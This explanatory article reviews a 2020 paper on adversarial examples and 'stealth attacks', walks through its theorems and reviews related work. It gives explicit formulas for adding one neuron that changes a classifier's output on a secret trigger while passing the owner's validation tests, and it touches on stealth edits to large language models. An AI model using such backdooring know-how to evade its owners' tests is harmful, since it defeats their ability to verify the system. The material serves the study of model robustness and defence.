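# Tyukin, Higham and Gorban's 2020 paper on adversarial examples and stealth attacks

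## What the paper set out to study, and where the idea came from

"On adversarial examples and stealth attacks in artificial intelligence systems" is a six-page theoretical paper by the mathematicians Ivan Tyukin, Desmond Higham and Alexander Gorban. They posted it on the preprint server arXiv in April 2020 and presented it the same year at the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks (IJCNN). They studied two ways to attack a classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as photographs or medical scans into categories. In the first, the attacker leaves the classifier alone and alters an input slightly so that the classifier puts it in a different category. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and researchers had studied the problem since about 2013. In the second, the attacker alters the classifier so that it gives a chosen answer on one secret input, the trigger,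 and its usual answers whenever the owner tests it. Tyukin, Higham and Gorban named this a stealth attack. They ran no experiments but proved one theorem about each attack. In both theorems, the danger depends on the number of dimensions in which the classifier makes its decision.

Tyukin, of King's College London, works on the extreme sensitivity of some AI models to minor changes in their input or internal structure, which he called AI fragility in a 2024 talk, *The inevitability and typicality of instabilities and fragility in AI*. Higham is a professor of numerical analysis. According to his University of Edinburgh profile (2025), his research centres on random processes in computation and includes exposing, and where possible fixing, weaknesses in AI systems used for high-stakes decisions. Gorban, of the University of Leicester, had worked with Tyukin for some years on how random points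 are arranged in spaces of many dimensions, and the stealth attack came out of that work. The subject has roots in nineteenth-century statistical physics, as Gorban and Tyukin explained in *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018).

### Feature vectors, neurons and the owner's tests

The early layers of a modern image classifier turn the image into a list of n numbers, called the feature vector, and the last layers use that list to make a decision. The number n is the dimension. Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021), in a longer sequel, *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks*, write the whole system as F(Φ(u)), where Φ turns an input u into its feature vector and F turns the feature vector into an output. An attack on the system is a change to F. The system need not be a neural network, and the sequel also mentions decision trees and forests.

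Tyukin, Higham and Gorban place all feature vectors inside the unit ball, the set of vectors whose squared entries add up to at most 1. This loses little generality, since dividing every vector in a finite collection by a large enough number brings them all inside.

A neuron is the smallest working part of a neural network. It multiplies each entry of a list x by the matching weight in a list w, adds up the results, subtracts a number b called the bias, and applies an activation function g, giving the output g(w·x − b). The two activation functions that matter here are the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−s) for a total s, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Suppose a neuron has weights (1, 2) and bias 1. The list (0.2, 0.5) gives a total of 0.2, so a ReLU outputs 0.2. The list (0.1, 0.3) gives −0.3, so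 a ReLU outputs zero, while a sigmoid outputs about 0.43.

The points where the total is zero form a flat boundary, which is a line when n is 2, a plane when n is 3, and a hyperplane when n is larger. On one side of this boundary, a ReLU neuron contributes nothing to the rest of the network. A sigmoid neuron always contributes something, but multiplying its weights and bias by a large enough factor makes its contribution on that side as small as we like.

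The owner checks the system with a validation set, a finite collection of test inputs. In Tyukin and colleagues' account, the owner records the clean system's output on each input, keeps the list secret, and later checks that the system still reproduces it. This is stricter than the usual practice of measuring the percentage of correct answers, because a tampered system could swap one error for another and keep its percentage, but it would fail this check.

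### An attacker on the development team

Tyukin, Higham and Gorban imagined the attacker as a "mischievous, disgruntled, malevolent or corrupt" member of the team that builds the system. This person can edit the code and parameters. In the sequel they added outsiders with similar access: someone who shares a trained model in a public repository, supplies one as the starting point for another application, or trains one for a customer in the cloud.

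For the attack to succeed, the output must change by no more than a tolerance ε, which can be zero, on every validation input, and by at least Δ, which is large enough to change the category, on the trigger. Neither condition depends on the correct answer, so the definition also covers a system that was wrong about the trigger before the attack.

The attacker may change only a single node of the network. They have never seen the validation set and know only an upper bound, M, on its size.

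An attacker who had the validation set and could retrain the network would face a much easier task. They could combine the owner's inputs and the network's existing outputs with the trigger and its desired output, then train until the network reproduced all of these outputs. The network would usually have room to learn the extra rule, because modern networks often have far more parameters than training examples, as Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*. It is not surprising that such an attacker succeeds, and Tyukin, Higham and Gorban set this case aside. They asked instead whether an attacker who cannot see the validation set could make one small edit to the network without changing its outputs on that set. This attacker cannot check the edit against the owner's data, so the answer is given as a probability.

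### Correctors

Gorban, Tyukin and their co-workers first developed the device behind the attack to fix errors in AI systems already in use. They wanted an alternative to retraining, which takes a lot of resources for a large system and can introduce new mistakes while removing old ones. *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* (Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues, 2018) describes this alternative, a small external unit called a corrector. It should be simple, preserve the system's existing skills, learn in one step, and allow later fixes without undoing earlier ones. One part of the corrector recognises situations in which the old system is likely to be wrong, and the other supplies a new decision for them. In all other situations, the old system works as before. Engineers can add further correctors on top of the first. In an earlier trial on a network that detects pedestrians in video,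 the group removed spurious detections in one step with almost no loss in the network's other performance.

The recognising part can be as small as a single neuron, even though a neuron can only separate inputs with one flat boundary. If a thousand points are scattered at random over a disc, a randomly chosen one will almost certainly have others on every side, so no straight line can separate it from the rest. In high dimension, a flat boundary that separates the point very likely does exist, an effect called stochastic separation. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin (2026), in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, give the example of 3 million points drawn at random from a ball in 50 dimensions. With probability above 0.99, every point can be separated from all the others by a flat boundary. David Donoho and Jared Tanner had described the effect for one family of random data in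 2009 and counted it among the surprises of high-dimensional geometry. Gorban and Tyukin later showed that a standard formula, Fisher's linear discriminant, gives the boundary directly, with no search.

Gorban and colleagues warn that the dimension that matters can be much smaller than the number of features, because real feature vectors rarely vary in every available direction.

A neuron that outputs zero on all the old inputs and something positive on one new input can thus repair an error or plant one, depending on whether it is wired to push the output towards the right answer or a wrong one. The geometry is the same in both cases. Bastounis and colleagues, two of whom wrote the 2020 paper, say the attack framework goes back to the "more noble pursuit" of repairing errors. They add that an attacker need not enlarge the network, because large models contain many neurons that do almost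 nothing, and the attacker can overwrite one of these.

The proofs also draw on the 2018 paper on correctors. The probability estimate in the stealth-attack theorem comes from a proposition in that paper, as does a condition on the data in the theorem on adversarial examples. An engineer adding a corrector usually has the old data and can check that the new neuron doesn't change the network's outputs on it, but the attacker can't check this and has to rely on the estimate.

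### Backdoors before 2020

When the paper appeared in 2020, security researchers had already spent nearly three years altering models to misbehave on a secret input and behave well under test. They called this hidden behaviour a backdoor. The abstract's claim that stealth attacks are "introduced here for the first time" is therefore wrong if it refers to this general idea.

*BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), usually gets the credit for the idea. They poisoned the training data with doctored examples to produce a road-sign detector that lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary images but mistook a stop sign with a particular sticker for a speed-limit sign. Their attacker is closer to the one in the 2020 paper than this method suggests. In the March 2019 revision of *BadNets*, a year before Tyukin, Higham and Gorban's paper, the attacker may set the network's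 parameters by hand, and the user tests the delivered network on a private validation set that the attacker does not have. An attacker who cannot see the tests was therefore not new in 2020. The standard of success was different, since a BadNet passes if its overall accuracy stays above the user's target, whereas a stealth attack must preserve the output on each test input.

The nearest forerunner in mechanism is *PoTrojan* (February 2018), in which Zou, Shi and colleagues inserted extra neurons into a finished network and left all its existing parameters unchanged. Their smallest design uses one neuron. In a toy network that converts four-digit binary numbers to decimal, the added neuron sums the four digits and switches on only when the sum is exactly 4, which happens only for 1111. The network then answers 14 instead of 15, and its other fifteen answers do not change. They also tested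 the method on AlexNet and VGG16, two well-known image classifiers.

Zou and colleagues support their claim that accidental triggering is rare with an argument and some tests. Their single neuron has a special pulse activation function that responds only if the weighted sum hits one exact value, and they reason that other inputs will hardly ever hit it. (A three-neuron version uses ordinary step functions.) The single neuron in the 2020 paper can be an ordinary ReLU or sigmoid, which responds to everything on the far side of its boundary. That region is half of an infinite space rather than a thin slice, so it is much less obvious that no test input will fall there, and the paper uses stochastic separation to show that this is unlikely to happen.

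Other groups edited existing weights. Dumford and Scheirer (2018), in *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*, wanted a face-recognition system to accept an impostor as an enrolled user. Their program picks a random subset of the weights in one layer, perturbs them at random many times, and tests each altered network on a set of images. It keeps the version that accepts the impostor most often, provided accuracy on everyone else changes by less than 1.5 percentage points, then repeats the process with another subset. The attacker needs the trained network but not its original training or test data.

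In *Fault Sneaking Attack*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) replaced the random search with an optimisation to find the smallest change to the parameters that would give chosen images new labels without changing the labels of a further set of images. Accuracy fell by 0.8 percent on a standard collection of handwritten digits and by 1.0 percent on one of small photographs, and they could plant only about ten errors in the networks they used. Their attacker also does not know the owner's training or test data.

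None of these four works is among the 2020 paper's 34 references. In the sequel, Tyukin and colleagues discuss BadNets and distinguish their own attack from it in two ways. Their attack changes the outputs on the validation set by no more than an arbitrarily small margin, or not at all with ReLU neurons, and it needs no retraining. Both are fair distinctions from data poisoning, but the second doesn't separate a stealth attack from PoTrojan or the direct weight edits, which don't retrain the network either. The field as a whole was careless about who had done what first. Zou and colleagues wrote that theirs was the first work of its kind, and ten months later Dumford and Scheirer announced a new class of attack. In August 2020, four months after the stealth-attack paper appeared, Garg and Goel (2020) wrote in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* that researchers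 had so far applied the term "adversarial perturbation" only to inputs, and proposed extending it to weights.

Tyukin, Higham and Gorban contributed the name "stealth attack" and, more importantly, a guarantee that the attack is likely to go unnoticed. Earlier attackers altered a network, tested it on the images they had, and hoped it would behave the same way on the owner's images. The 2020 theorem covers any validation set of at most M inputs whose feature vectors lie in the n-dimensional unit ball. If the trigger's feature vector is a random point of that ball, the chance that the owner's tests expose the change is at most about M divided by 2^n, for the most favourable setting of the attacker's neuron. *Can We Rely on AI?* (2023) also calls the algorithm unusual because it can be analysed rigorously. The guarantee relies on the trigger's feature vector being random, but an attacker who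 wants a particular photograph to set off the misbehaviour cannot draw its feature vector at random.

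## Changing the input: when adversarial examples cannot be avoided

An adversarial example looks like an ordinary input to a person. Bastounis and colleagues took a photograph of a peacock that squeezenet, an 18-layer image classifier, labels correctly. When they changed its pixels by amounts too small to see, squeezenet labelled it a scorpion. Other changes made squeezenet label it a Rottweiler or a toaster. Bastounis and colleagues say they did not choose the photograph because it was easy to attack, and that experiments suggest the same vulnerability in every convolutional network (the standard design for images) and for almost any image.

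An attacker who can see inside the network can find such a change with little computation. They compute the gradient, which measures how fast the score for the correct class changes with each pixel, and shift every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers that score. Each shift has very little effect, but the effects add up. Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of 3,072 numbers, the number of values in a 32-by-32 colour image, and its weights have an average size of 1. Changing each number by 0.01, up or down to match the sign of its weight, moves the sum by about 31. With only ten numbers, the sum would move by 0.1.

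Tyukin, Higham and Gorban (2020) asked when such inputs must exist, regardless of how the classifier is built. In their definition, a feature vector x admits a δ-adversarial example if some vector y in the unit ball lies within distance δ of x and the classifier F gives it a different label (F(y) ≠ F(x)). The definition doesn't refer to the correct label, so a change from a wrong answer to a right one also counts. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* that this makes little difference when the classifier is accurate and the change is small.

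The meaning of the distance δ depends on what F represents. If F is the whole system, x is the image and δ measures a change to its pixels. If F is only the last layers, δ measures a change to an internal list of numbers. An attacker who controls only the image must then find one that produces y, a step the theorem does not cover.

### Three assumptions about one class

The theorem concerns a single class, with label A, and a region K of feature vectors that the classifier labels A. It has three assumptions.

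1. K fits inside a ball of radius r, where r is less than 1.
2. Within distance Δ of every point on the surface of that ball, there is a vector that the classifier puts in another class.
3. Inside the ball, the probability density of class A is at most C/(V r^n), where V is the volume of the n-dimensional unit ball. A random member of class A falls in K with probability at least ν.

The ball has volume V r^n, so data spread evenly over it would have density 1/(V r^n). The real density may therefore be at most C times this value at any point. The number ν allows for members of the class that lie outside the ball or that the classifier gets wrong.

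The third assumption is a local form of smeared absolute continuity, or SmAC, which Gorban and colleagues introduced in their work on correctors. Ordinary absolute continuity means that a set with zero volume has zero probability. This rules out very little in high dimension, because a set's volume can be positive but extremely small. The smeared version requires that any convex set taking up at most a fraction a^n of the unit ball's volume has probability at most Cb^n, for constants a, b and C that do not depend on n, with b below 1. Data spread evenly over a ball or a cube satisfy this condition, and so do points clustered in any way, once each is blurred by a random displacement of fixed size. The theorem requires this limit only inside the one ball, so the data may be more concentrated elsewhere.

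### The theorem and its proof

Draw an input at random, together with its true label, and choose any ε between 0 and r. Theorem 1 states that the input has an adversarial example within distance ε + Δ with probability at least

P(A) · max{ν − C(1 − ε/r)^n, 0},

where P(A) is the share of all inputs that belong to class A.

The proof compares the ball with a slightly smaller one. Volume in n dimensions grows with the nth power of the radius, so a ball with the same centre and radius r − ε has only (1 − ε/r)^n of the volume. The density is at most C times the even one, so a random member of class A falls in this inner ball with probability at most C(1 − ε/r)^n. It falls in K with probability at least ν. Subtracting, it falls in K and outside the inner ball with probability at least ν − C(1 − ε/r)^n. A point there is within ε of the surface, and another class lies within Δ of the surface, so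 a change of at most ε + Δ reaches a vector with a different label. Multiplying by P(A) gives the bound. (The published proof counts every class-A point in the outer shell, including any outside K to which the classifier already gives another label. Counting only the points in K closes that small gap and leaves the bound as it was.)

The outer 5 percent of the radius holds about 10 percent of a disc's area and 14 percent of a three-dimensional ball's volume. In 10 dimensions it holds 40 percent of the volume, and in 100 dimensions 99.4 percent. The theorem's bracket takes these values when ε/r is 0.05 and both ν and C equal 1, that is, when the data fill the ball evenly and the classifier labels all of it A. If the density can peak at 100 times the uniform level, the bracket stays at zero until n reaches 90, then rises to about 0.95 at n = 150.

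Because of the factor P(A), one of ten equally common classes can contribute at most 0.1, though the contributions add up if every class meets the assumptions. An attacker who can choose among inputs can succeed even when few of them are vulnerable. If each input has a 4 percent chance of being vulnerable, a batch of 100 independent inputs contains at least one vulnerable input with probability 0.98.

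Theorem 1 proves that the nearby vector exists but gives no way to find it. The path in the proof runs straight outwards from the centre of the ball and then across to another class, so an attacker would have to know where the centre and the other class are. In their summary table, Bastounis and colleagues credit the 2020 paper with an attack algorithm, which is true of the stealth attack but not of this theorem.

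### Where the guarantee runs out

Suppose the classifier labels the whole ball A, but the data fill only the inner ball of half the radius. The same probability now occupies 1/2^n of the volume, so C is 2^n. With ε/r = 0.05, the term to subtract is 1.9^n, so the bound is zero in every dimension. A zero bound is correct here, because even the outermost data point is r/2 from the surface, too far for a small change to move it there. Applying the theorem to the smaller ball brings C back to 1, but the nearest other class is at least r/2 from that ball's surface, so Δ has to be at least that large.

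Tyukin and colleagues concluded that a robust system needs either concentrated data or a low-dimensional decision space. The theorem supports only the weaker claim that its guarantee of fragility may apply when a system has neither. Low dimension shrinks the theorem's lower bound on fragility, but a classifier can fail everywhere even when that bound is small. Concentrated data help only if the classifier leaves empty space around them.

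### The same conclusion from a different inequality

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) had already reached a similar result in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* They used isoperimetric inequalities, which give the minimum amount a set grows when all points within a given distance are added to it. On a high-dimensional sphere, any set that covers at least half the surface covers nearly all of it after a small expansion. If a classifier assigns at most half the sphere to a class, the rest covers at least half, so nearly every point is a short distance from it. A random member of the class is therefore already misclassified or has an adversarial example within ε, with probability at least 1 − 0.63·D·e^(−(n−1)ε²/2). D is the peak density of the class relative to a uniform distribution, and it plays the same role as C. With D = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 0.62 at n = 101 and 0.996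 at n = 1,001. They also proved a version for the cube, which contains all images with pixel values between 0 and 1.

Shafahi and colleagues assume much less about the classifier. They use geometry to prove that the boundary is close, for a class region of any shape, whereas Tyukin, Higham and Gorban assume in their second condition that another class comes within Δ of the whole surface. But the later theorem has a proof of a few lines and needs the density limit only inside one ball.

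Shafahi and colleagues also disputed the role of dimension. They enlarged MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. They proved that this leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged relative to the size of the image, even though it multiplies the dimension. The copied pixels add no new directions in which the data can vary, so the density peaks rise and cancel the effect of the higher dimension. They then compared digits enlarged to 3,136 dimensions with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072. Classifiers for the photographs were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training (training on attacked images). Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the distribution of the data is the main cause of vulnerability. They called the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer depends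 on the data, the strength of the attacker and the measure of distance.

### Are real images spread out?

Both theorems require data without extreme density peaks. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) objected in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that natural images probably do not meet this condition, since people classify them very reliably despite small changes. They proved that whenever a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have most of its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with n. The proof is much like the shell argument in reverse. In high dimension, removing a thin layer from a region removes nearly all of its volume, and the safe points must lie in what remains.

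Concentration alone is not enough, because two classes could concentrate in the same small region. Pal and colleagues showed that a robust classifier exists if the classes concentrate in regions that stay well apart. In their example on the sphere, all of class 1 lies within distance 0.1 of a single point, with a density that grows without limit towards it, and class 2 is spread evenly over the rest. Shafahi and colleagues' bound is vacuous in this case, and one flat boundary separates the classes robustly. For instance, a change of 0.01 can move only about a tenth of class 1 across the boundary. The example does not contradict either inevitability theorem, because it breaks their assumptions. It does show that the theorems cannot settle whether image classifiers have to be fragile until someone measures how images are distributed.

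Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made such measurements by shrinking high-resolution photographs to a range of sizes, which changed the dimension but kept the content the same. As resolution rose, the volume each class occupied shrank exponentially, as Pal and colleagues would expect and contrary to what the inevitability theorems assume. Adversarial examples nevertheless became easier to make, even against networks hardened to resist them. Forcing a particular wrong label was only slightly harder than forcing any wrong label, and the difference narrowed as resolution rose. The researchers leave open whether the data's geometry or the networks' design is the cause.

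Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They compared real images of a class with everything that a network confidently assigns to it. In CIFAR-10, the real images in a class vary in roughly 20 dimensions. The images that a standard network labels "cat" with over 90 percent confidence vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, and many of them look like noise to a person. A region that extends in so many dimensions passes close to almost every image, including those of dogs and aeroplanes. That network classified 94.78 percent of ordinary test images correctly, but none once an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional class regions resisted attack better, but even the most robust had regions with far more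 dimensions than the real classes. This is a correlation, and Salvatore and colleagues derive the link between dimension and fragility only in a simplified model.

On this evidence, image classifiers were still vulnerable in 2026, but Theorem 1 is probably not the reason, because data that vary in only 20 of 3,072 directions have no usable density limit in the full space. The networks seem to fail because their decision boundaries lie close to the data in directions in which the data don't vary, and a better classifier might avoid this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, also concludes that high-dimensional geometry alone is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) proves that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples before any training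 on data, which weakens the case for blaming image data alone. The measurements of image data concern pixels, and the feature vectors inside a trained network may be distributed differently.

### Why random testing misses the problem

Tyukin, Higham and Gorban left open the question of how often random noise, rather than a deliberate attack, changes a classifier's answer. They returned to it with Sutton, Zhou and colleagues in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023). In their basic model, each of two classes occupies a unit ball, with its density limited by the SmAC condition. The balls overlap heavily, and the classifier uses the flat boundary midway between their centres. Most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to any flat slice through its centre, so typical points are almost exactly as far from the boundary as the centre is.

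If the centres are 0.05 from the boundary, points are spread evenly through both balls and n is 10,000, the paper's formulas imply that the classifier mislabels at most about 2 points in a million. Yet a push of length 0.1 in the right direction changes the label of more than 99.999 percent of points. A random push of up to that length changes the label of at most about 3 in 100,000, because a random direction in high dimension is almost perpendicular to the right one. The gradient gives the right direction exactly, so this model also provides a way to find the push, which Theorem 1 does not.

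Sutton and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. In the typical two-class problem from CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 95.8 percent and a gradient attack succeeded on 90 percent of test images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each image where the attack had succeeded. Changes up to twice the size of the successful attack altered the label of 0.17 percent of these images, compared with 2.6 percent at up to five times the size and 41 percent at ten times. For ResNet50, a large network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the attack succeeded on 94.2 percent of images, and random changes up to ten times as large altered the label of only 2.5 percent of those. Adding random noise during training on CIFAR-10 gave little protection against attacks and reduced accuracy considerably.

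The model correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. For a flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions, a random change of up to five times the shortest distance should cross with a probability of at most about 3 in 10^28, so 2,000 attempts per image would never show a crossing. The mismatch means that either real boundaries curve or the attack had not found the shortest way across. Sutton and colleagues also proved a general version that allows a curved boundary and needs no density condition. Its bounds depend on how much of the data lies near the boundary, so it describes what follows if typical images are close to another class and does not answer Pal and colleagues' objection.

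### What the theorems mean for regulation

In their survey of inevitability results, Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin cite a requirement in the European Union's AI Act that high-risk systems be resilient to outsiders who exploit their vulnerabilities to alter their behaviour or outputs. (They describe the Act as in force, but their reference for the wording is the set of amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, not the final text.) They accept that there is "currently a gap between rigorous results and practical computation", but still think the theory gives a plausible broad explanation of the weaknesses seen in practice, and that anyone who writes general, unquantified rules on reliability must acknowledge it. Higham had gone further in *Can We Rely on AI?*, writing that goals such as robustness are, in a well-defined sense, "mathematically unachievable".

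The demand for precise wording is sound regardless of the dispute about data. A rule that requires only that a system be "resilient" does not specify how large a change the system must withstand or how often it may fail. Without those numbers, nobody can test compliance or compare the rule with a theorem. "Mathematically unachievable" is too strong for image classifiers in general. It holds for data that satisfy the theorems' assumptions, but the 2026 measurements suggest that photographs do not.

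## Changing the system: how one neuron can pass every test and still misbehave

In the second half of the 2020 paper, Tyukin, Higham and Gorban turned from altered inputs to an altered classifier. They took F to give a single number, such as the score for one category. The attacker has a trigger with feature vector x′ and wants to replace F with an altered system Fₐ that meets two conditions:

- |Fₐ(x) − F(x)| ≤ ε for every x in the validation set, which holds at most M vectors;
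- Fₐ(x′) = F(x′) + Δ.

Here ε and Δ measure changes in the output, whereas in Theorem 1 they were distances between feature vectors. Suppose a classifier scores an image 7 for "dog" and 3 for "cat", and picks the higher score. An attacker who adds 5 to the cat score for this image raises it to 8, so the classifier answers "cat". In the sequel, Tyukin and colleagues required only that the output change by at least Δ, in either direction.

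### The attack neuron

The attacker adds the output of one neuron to the system:

Fₐ(x) = F(x) + D·g(κ(x·x′) − b), with b = κ(1 + γ)|x′|²/2.

The neuron's weights are κx′, a multiple of the trigger's feature vector, so inputs that point in the same direction as the trigger give the largest totals. The bias b sets the boundary that x·x′ must pass. This boundary is halfway between |x′|², the value of x·x′ for the trigger itself, and γ|x′|², where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the attacker picks. The factor κ controls how steeply the neuron responds around the boundary, and D scales the result.

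The neuron's total is κz on the trigger, where z = (1 − γ)|x′|²/2, and below −κz on any input x for which x·x′ is less than γ|x′|². The attack works if every validation input satisfies this inequality and the attacker has chosen κ and D so that D·g(κz) is at least Δ and D·g(−κz) is at most ε.

A ReLU meets the second requirement automatically because it returns exactly zero for a negative total. The altered system then gives the same output as the original on every validation input, so ε can be zero. Setting D to 1 and κ to 2Δ/((1 − γ)|x′|²) raises the system's output on the trigger by exactly Δ.

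A sigmoid never reaches zero, but its output at κz is e^(κz) times its output at −κz. The attacker therefore needs κz to be at least ln(Δ/ε). For example, with γ = 0.9 and a trigger of length 1, the attacker can add Δ = 5 on the trigger and at most ε = 0.01 on the validation set by taking κ ≈ 124 and D ≈ 5.01.

Tyukin, Higham and Gorban also allowed bell-shaped activation functions, which peak at zero and fall off on both sides. They noted that an attacker can build one from two sigmoids. Much like the pulse neuron in PoTrojan, a neuron with this activation responds only to inputs in a slab around the trigger, rather than to every input beyond a boundary.

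As a two-dimensional example of the ReLU version, let x′ be (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1, with γ = 0.9 and Dκ = 100. The neuron adds 100 times the amount by which x·x′ exceeds 0.95.

- For the trigger, x·x′ is 1, so the output rises by 5.
- For (0.5, 0.5), x·x′ is 0.7, so the output does not change.
- For (0.9, 0.4), x·x′ is 0.96, so the output rises by 1.

The boundary cuts off only about 0.7 percent of the disc, but the third point lies in that part. If that point is in the validation set, the owner will see a changed output.

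### Theorem 2 and its proof

The attacker can't see the validation points, so the proof takes one of them, y, and asks which triggers it would spoil. The point y causes trouble if x′·y ≥ γ|x′|². Dividing by γ and completing the square turns this into

|x′ − y/(2γ)| ≤ |y|/(2γ).

The spoiled triggers therefore lie in a ball with centre y/(2γ) and radius |y|/(2γ). Since y has length at most 1, the radius is at most 1/(2γ), and the ball's volume is at most (1/(2γ))^n times the unit ball's. In two dimensions, the point (0.9, 0.4) spoils the triggers in a disc of radius 0.547, which covers at most 30 percent of the unit disc. In 100 dimensions, a ball of that radius has less than 10^−26 of the unit ball's volume.

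Together, M validation points spoil at most M times the share of one. If the attacker draws x′ evenly from the unit ball, the attack succeeds with probability at least

1 − M(1/(2γ))^n.

This is Theorem 2. It is informative only when γ exceeds 1/2, because otherwise the estimate for a single point is already 1 or more.

The proof makes no assumption about how the validation points are distributed, as Gorban and colleagues stressed for the proposition behind it, so the owner may arrange them in any way that does not depend on the trigger. The theorem does not consider an owner who inspects the altered network. That owner could find the trigger's direction from the attack neuron's weights, which are a multiple of x′.

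The measurements that cast doubt on Theorem 1 for photographs therefore do not count against Theorem 2 in the same way. If the owner's feature vectors vary in only 20 of 1,000 directions, a trigger drawn from the whole ball is nearly perpendicular to all of those vectors and so is easier to separate from them. But the attacker then has to find an image with such an unusual feature vector.

The validation points need not be drawn uniformly. Gorban and colleagues proved a version in which the probability density may reach C/r^n times the uniform level, and the chance that M validation points expose the attack is then at most MC(1/(2rγ))^n. With n = 100, γ = 0.9, C = 1 and r = 0.8, the density may peak at about 5 billion times the uniform level. Even so, a million validation points would expose the attack with probability at most about 1.5 × 10^−10.

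### How many tests would be enough?

At γ = 0.9, with n = 10 and M = 10,000, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of success is about −27, so it guarantees nothing. Raising the dimension to 20 raises the bound to about 0.92. With n = 100 and a million validation points, the chance of failure is at most about 3 × 10^−20.

These figures are conservative for a ReLU. The proof treats an attack as failed once x·x′ reaches γ|x′|² for some validation point, but a ReLU outputs zero until x·x′ exceeds (1 + γ)|x′|²/2. Repeating the argument with this threshold replaces 2γ with 1 + γ, which raises the bound for n = 20 from 0.92 to 0.97 and gives useful bounds even when γ is below 1/2. Tyukin, Higham and Gorban said they had not looked for the tightest estimates.

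As γ approaches 1, the failure chance approaches M/2^n. This is the basis for the abstract's claim that stealth attacks are hard to spot unless the validation set is exponentially large. Certain detection would take at least 2^n tests, which is about a million for n = 20 and about 1.3 × 10^30 for n = 100. Even that many may fall well short, because points bunched together spoil many of the same triggers and points near the centre spoil fewer. If no validation vector is longer than 0.5, each one spoils at most about 1/4^n of the ball.

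The limit of 2^n also depends on drawing the trigger from the solid ball. In the sequel, the attacker draws it from a sphere instead. For a trigger of length 1, only validation points in a small cap around it can make the attack fail, and the attacker can shrink this cap as much as they like by moving γ towards 1. For n = 10 and M = 10,000, the 2020 bound gives no guarantee for any γ, but the new formula with γ = 0.99 gives a failure chance of at most 3 in 100,000. This assumes that the attacker can find an input whose feature vector matches the chosen point exactly, and a ReLU neuron needs weights ten times as large as at γ = 0.9. Dimension therefore matters less than the 2020 paper suggested. A low dimension does not rule the attack out, but dimension does affect how large the weights must be and how closely the attacker must match the chosen point.

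### A random trigger, not a chosen photograph

The introduction to the 2020 paper mentions "a particular image whose classification the attacker wishes to override". Theorem 2 does not cover this case because it assumes that x′ is random. If the validation set contains an image similar to the chosen one, the attack neuron may respond to that image too. The sequel handles a chosen image by altering it slightly so that its features match a random point near the original features.

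The attacker also needs a real input that produces the random feature vector, a condition that Tyukin and colleagues later named input reachability. This condition can be severely restrictive. Many networks compute their features with ReLUs, so no entry of the feature vector can be negative. A random point of the ball has no negative entries with probability 1/2^n, or about one in a million for n = 20. An attacker could restrict the draw to that part of the ball, but the density there would be 2^n times that of a uniform draw from the whole ball. The bound then becomes 1 − M/γ^n, which is never positive. The attack may still work on such a network, but this argument does not prove that it will.

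The sequel avoids the restriction by recombining the features near a given input into a smaller set that the attacker can vary freely. In *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used the same idea to mark a model as its owner's property, but they worked in the opposite order. They drew the neuron's weights at random and then searched for an image that makes the neuron respond strongly.

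When an attacker can reach only some feature vectors, n is no longer the right measure of difficulty. *Stealth edits to large language models* (2024) shows that, for triggers drawn from any distribution of prompts, the chance that a fixed test prompt sets off the attack is at most 2^(−(1 + d)/2). Here d is the intrinsic dimension of the triggers' feature vectors, measured at a scale that depends on the neuron's threshold. If d is 100, the bound is about 6 × 10^−16. If the available triggers vary in only a few directions, the bound is weak even for a system with thousands of features.

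### Behaviour outside the validation set

Passing the owner's tests does not guarantee normal behaviour on other inputs. A near-copy of the trigger will often activate the attack neuron too. An input unrelated to the trigger has the same chance of altering the output as a validation point does, at most (1/(2γ))^n, or about 1 in 127,000 for n = 20 and γ = 0.9. At that rate, a service that handles a million unrelated inputs a day could produce up to eight altered outputs daily, averaged over the triggers the attacker might have drawn. Most of the changes might be too small to change the assigned category. In 100 dimensions, the expected number of altered outputs is negligible.

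### How small is the change?

The 2020 paper calls a stealth attack a small perturbation of the system, meaning that it affects only one or a few nodes. The numbers inside those nodes can still be large. In the two-dimensional example, the output has to rise by 5 over a distance of 0.05, so the neuron has a slope of 100. The sigmoid with κ ≈ 124 has a slope of about 156 at its steepest.

A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change, and engineers use estimates of it to judge the network's quality. Tyukin, Higham and Gorban pointed out that an attack through a smooth activation function may need a large Lipschitz constant, so a large value is also consistent with susceptibility to stealth attacks. They called ReLU systems "particularly prone" to changes that are hard to spot. A ReLU attack neuron is also steep in places, but when the attack succeeds,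 it is flat at every validation point. An owner who estimates the Lipschitz constant from slopes at those points will see no change, while a calculation from the weights would include the steep part.

A low Lipschitz constant in the original network offers no protection either. Bastounis and colleagues explain that a standard upper bound on this constant, the product of the norms of the network's weight matrices, is uninformative here because it measures sensitivity to changes in the input, while a stealth attacker changes the weights.

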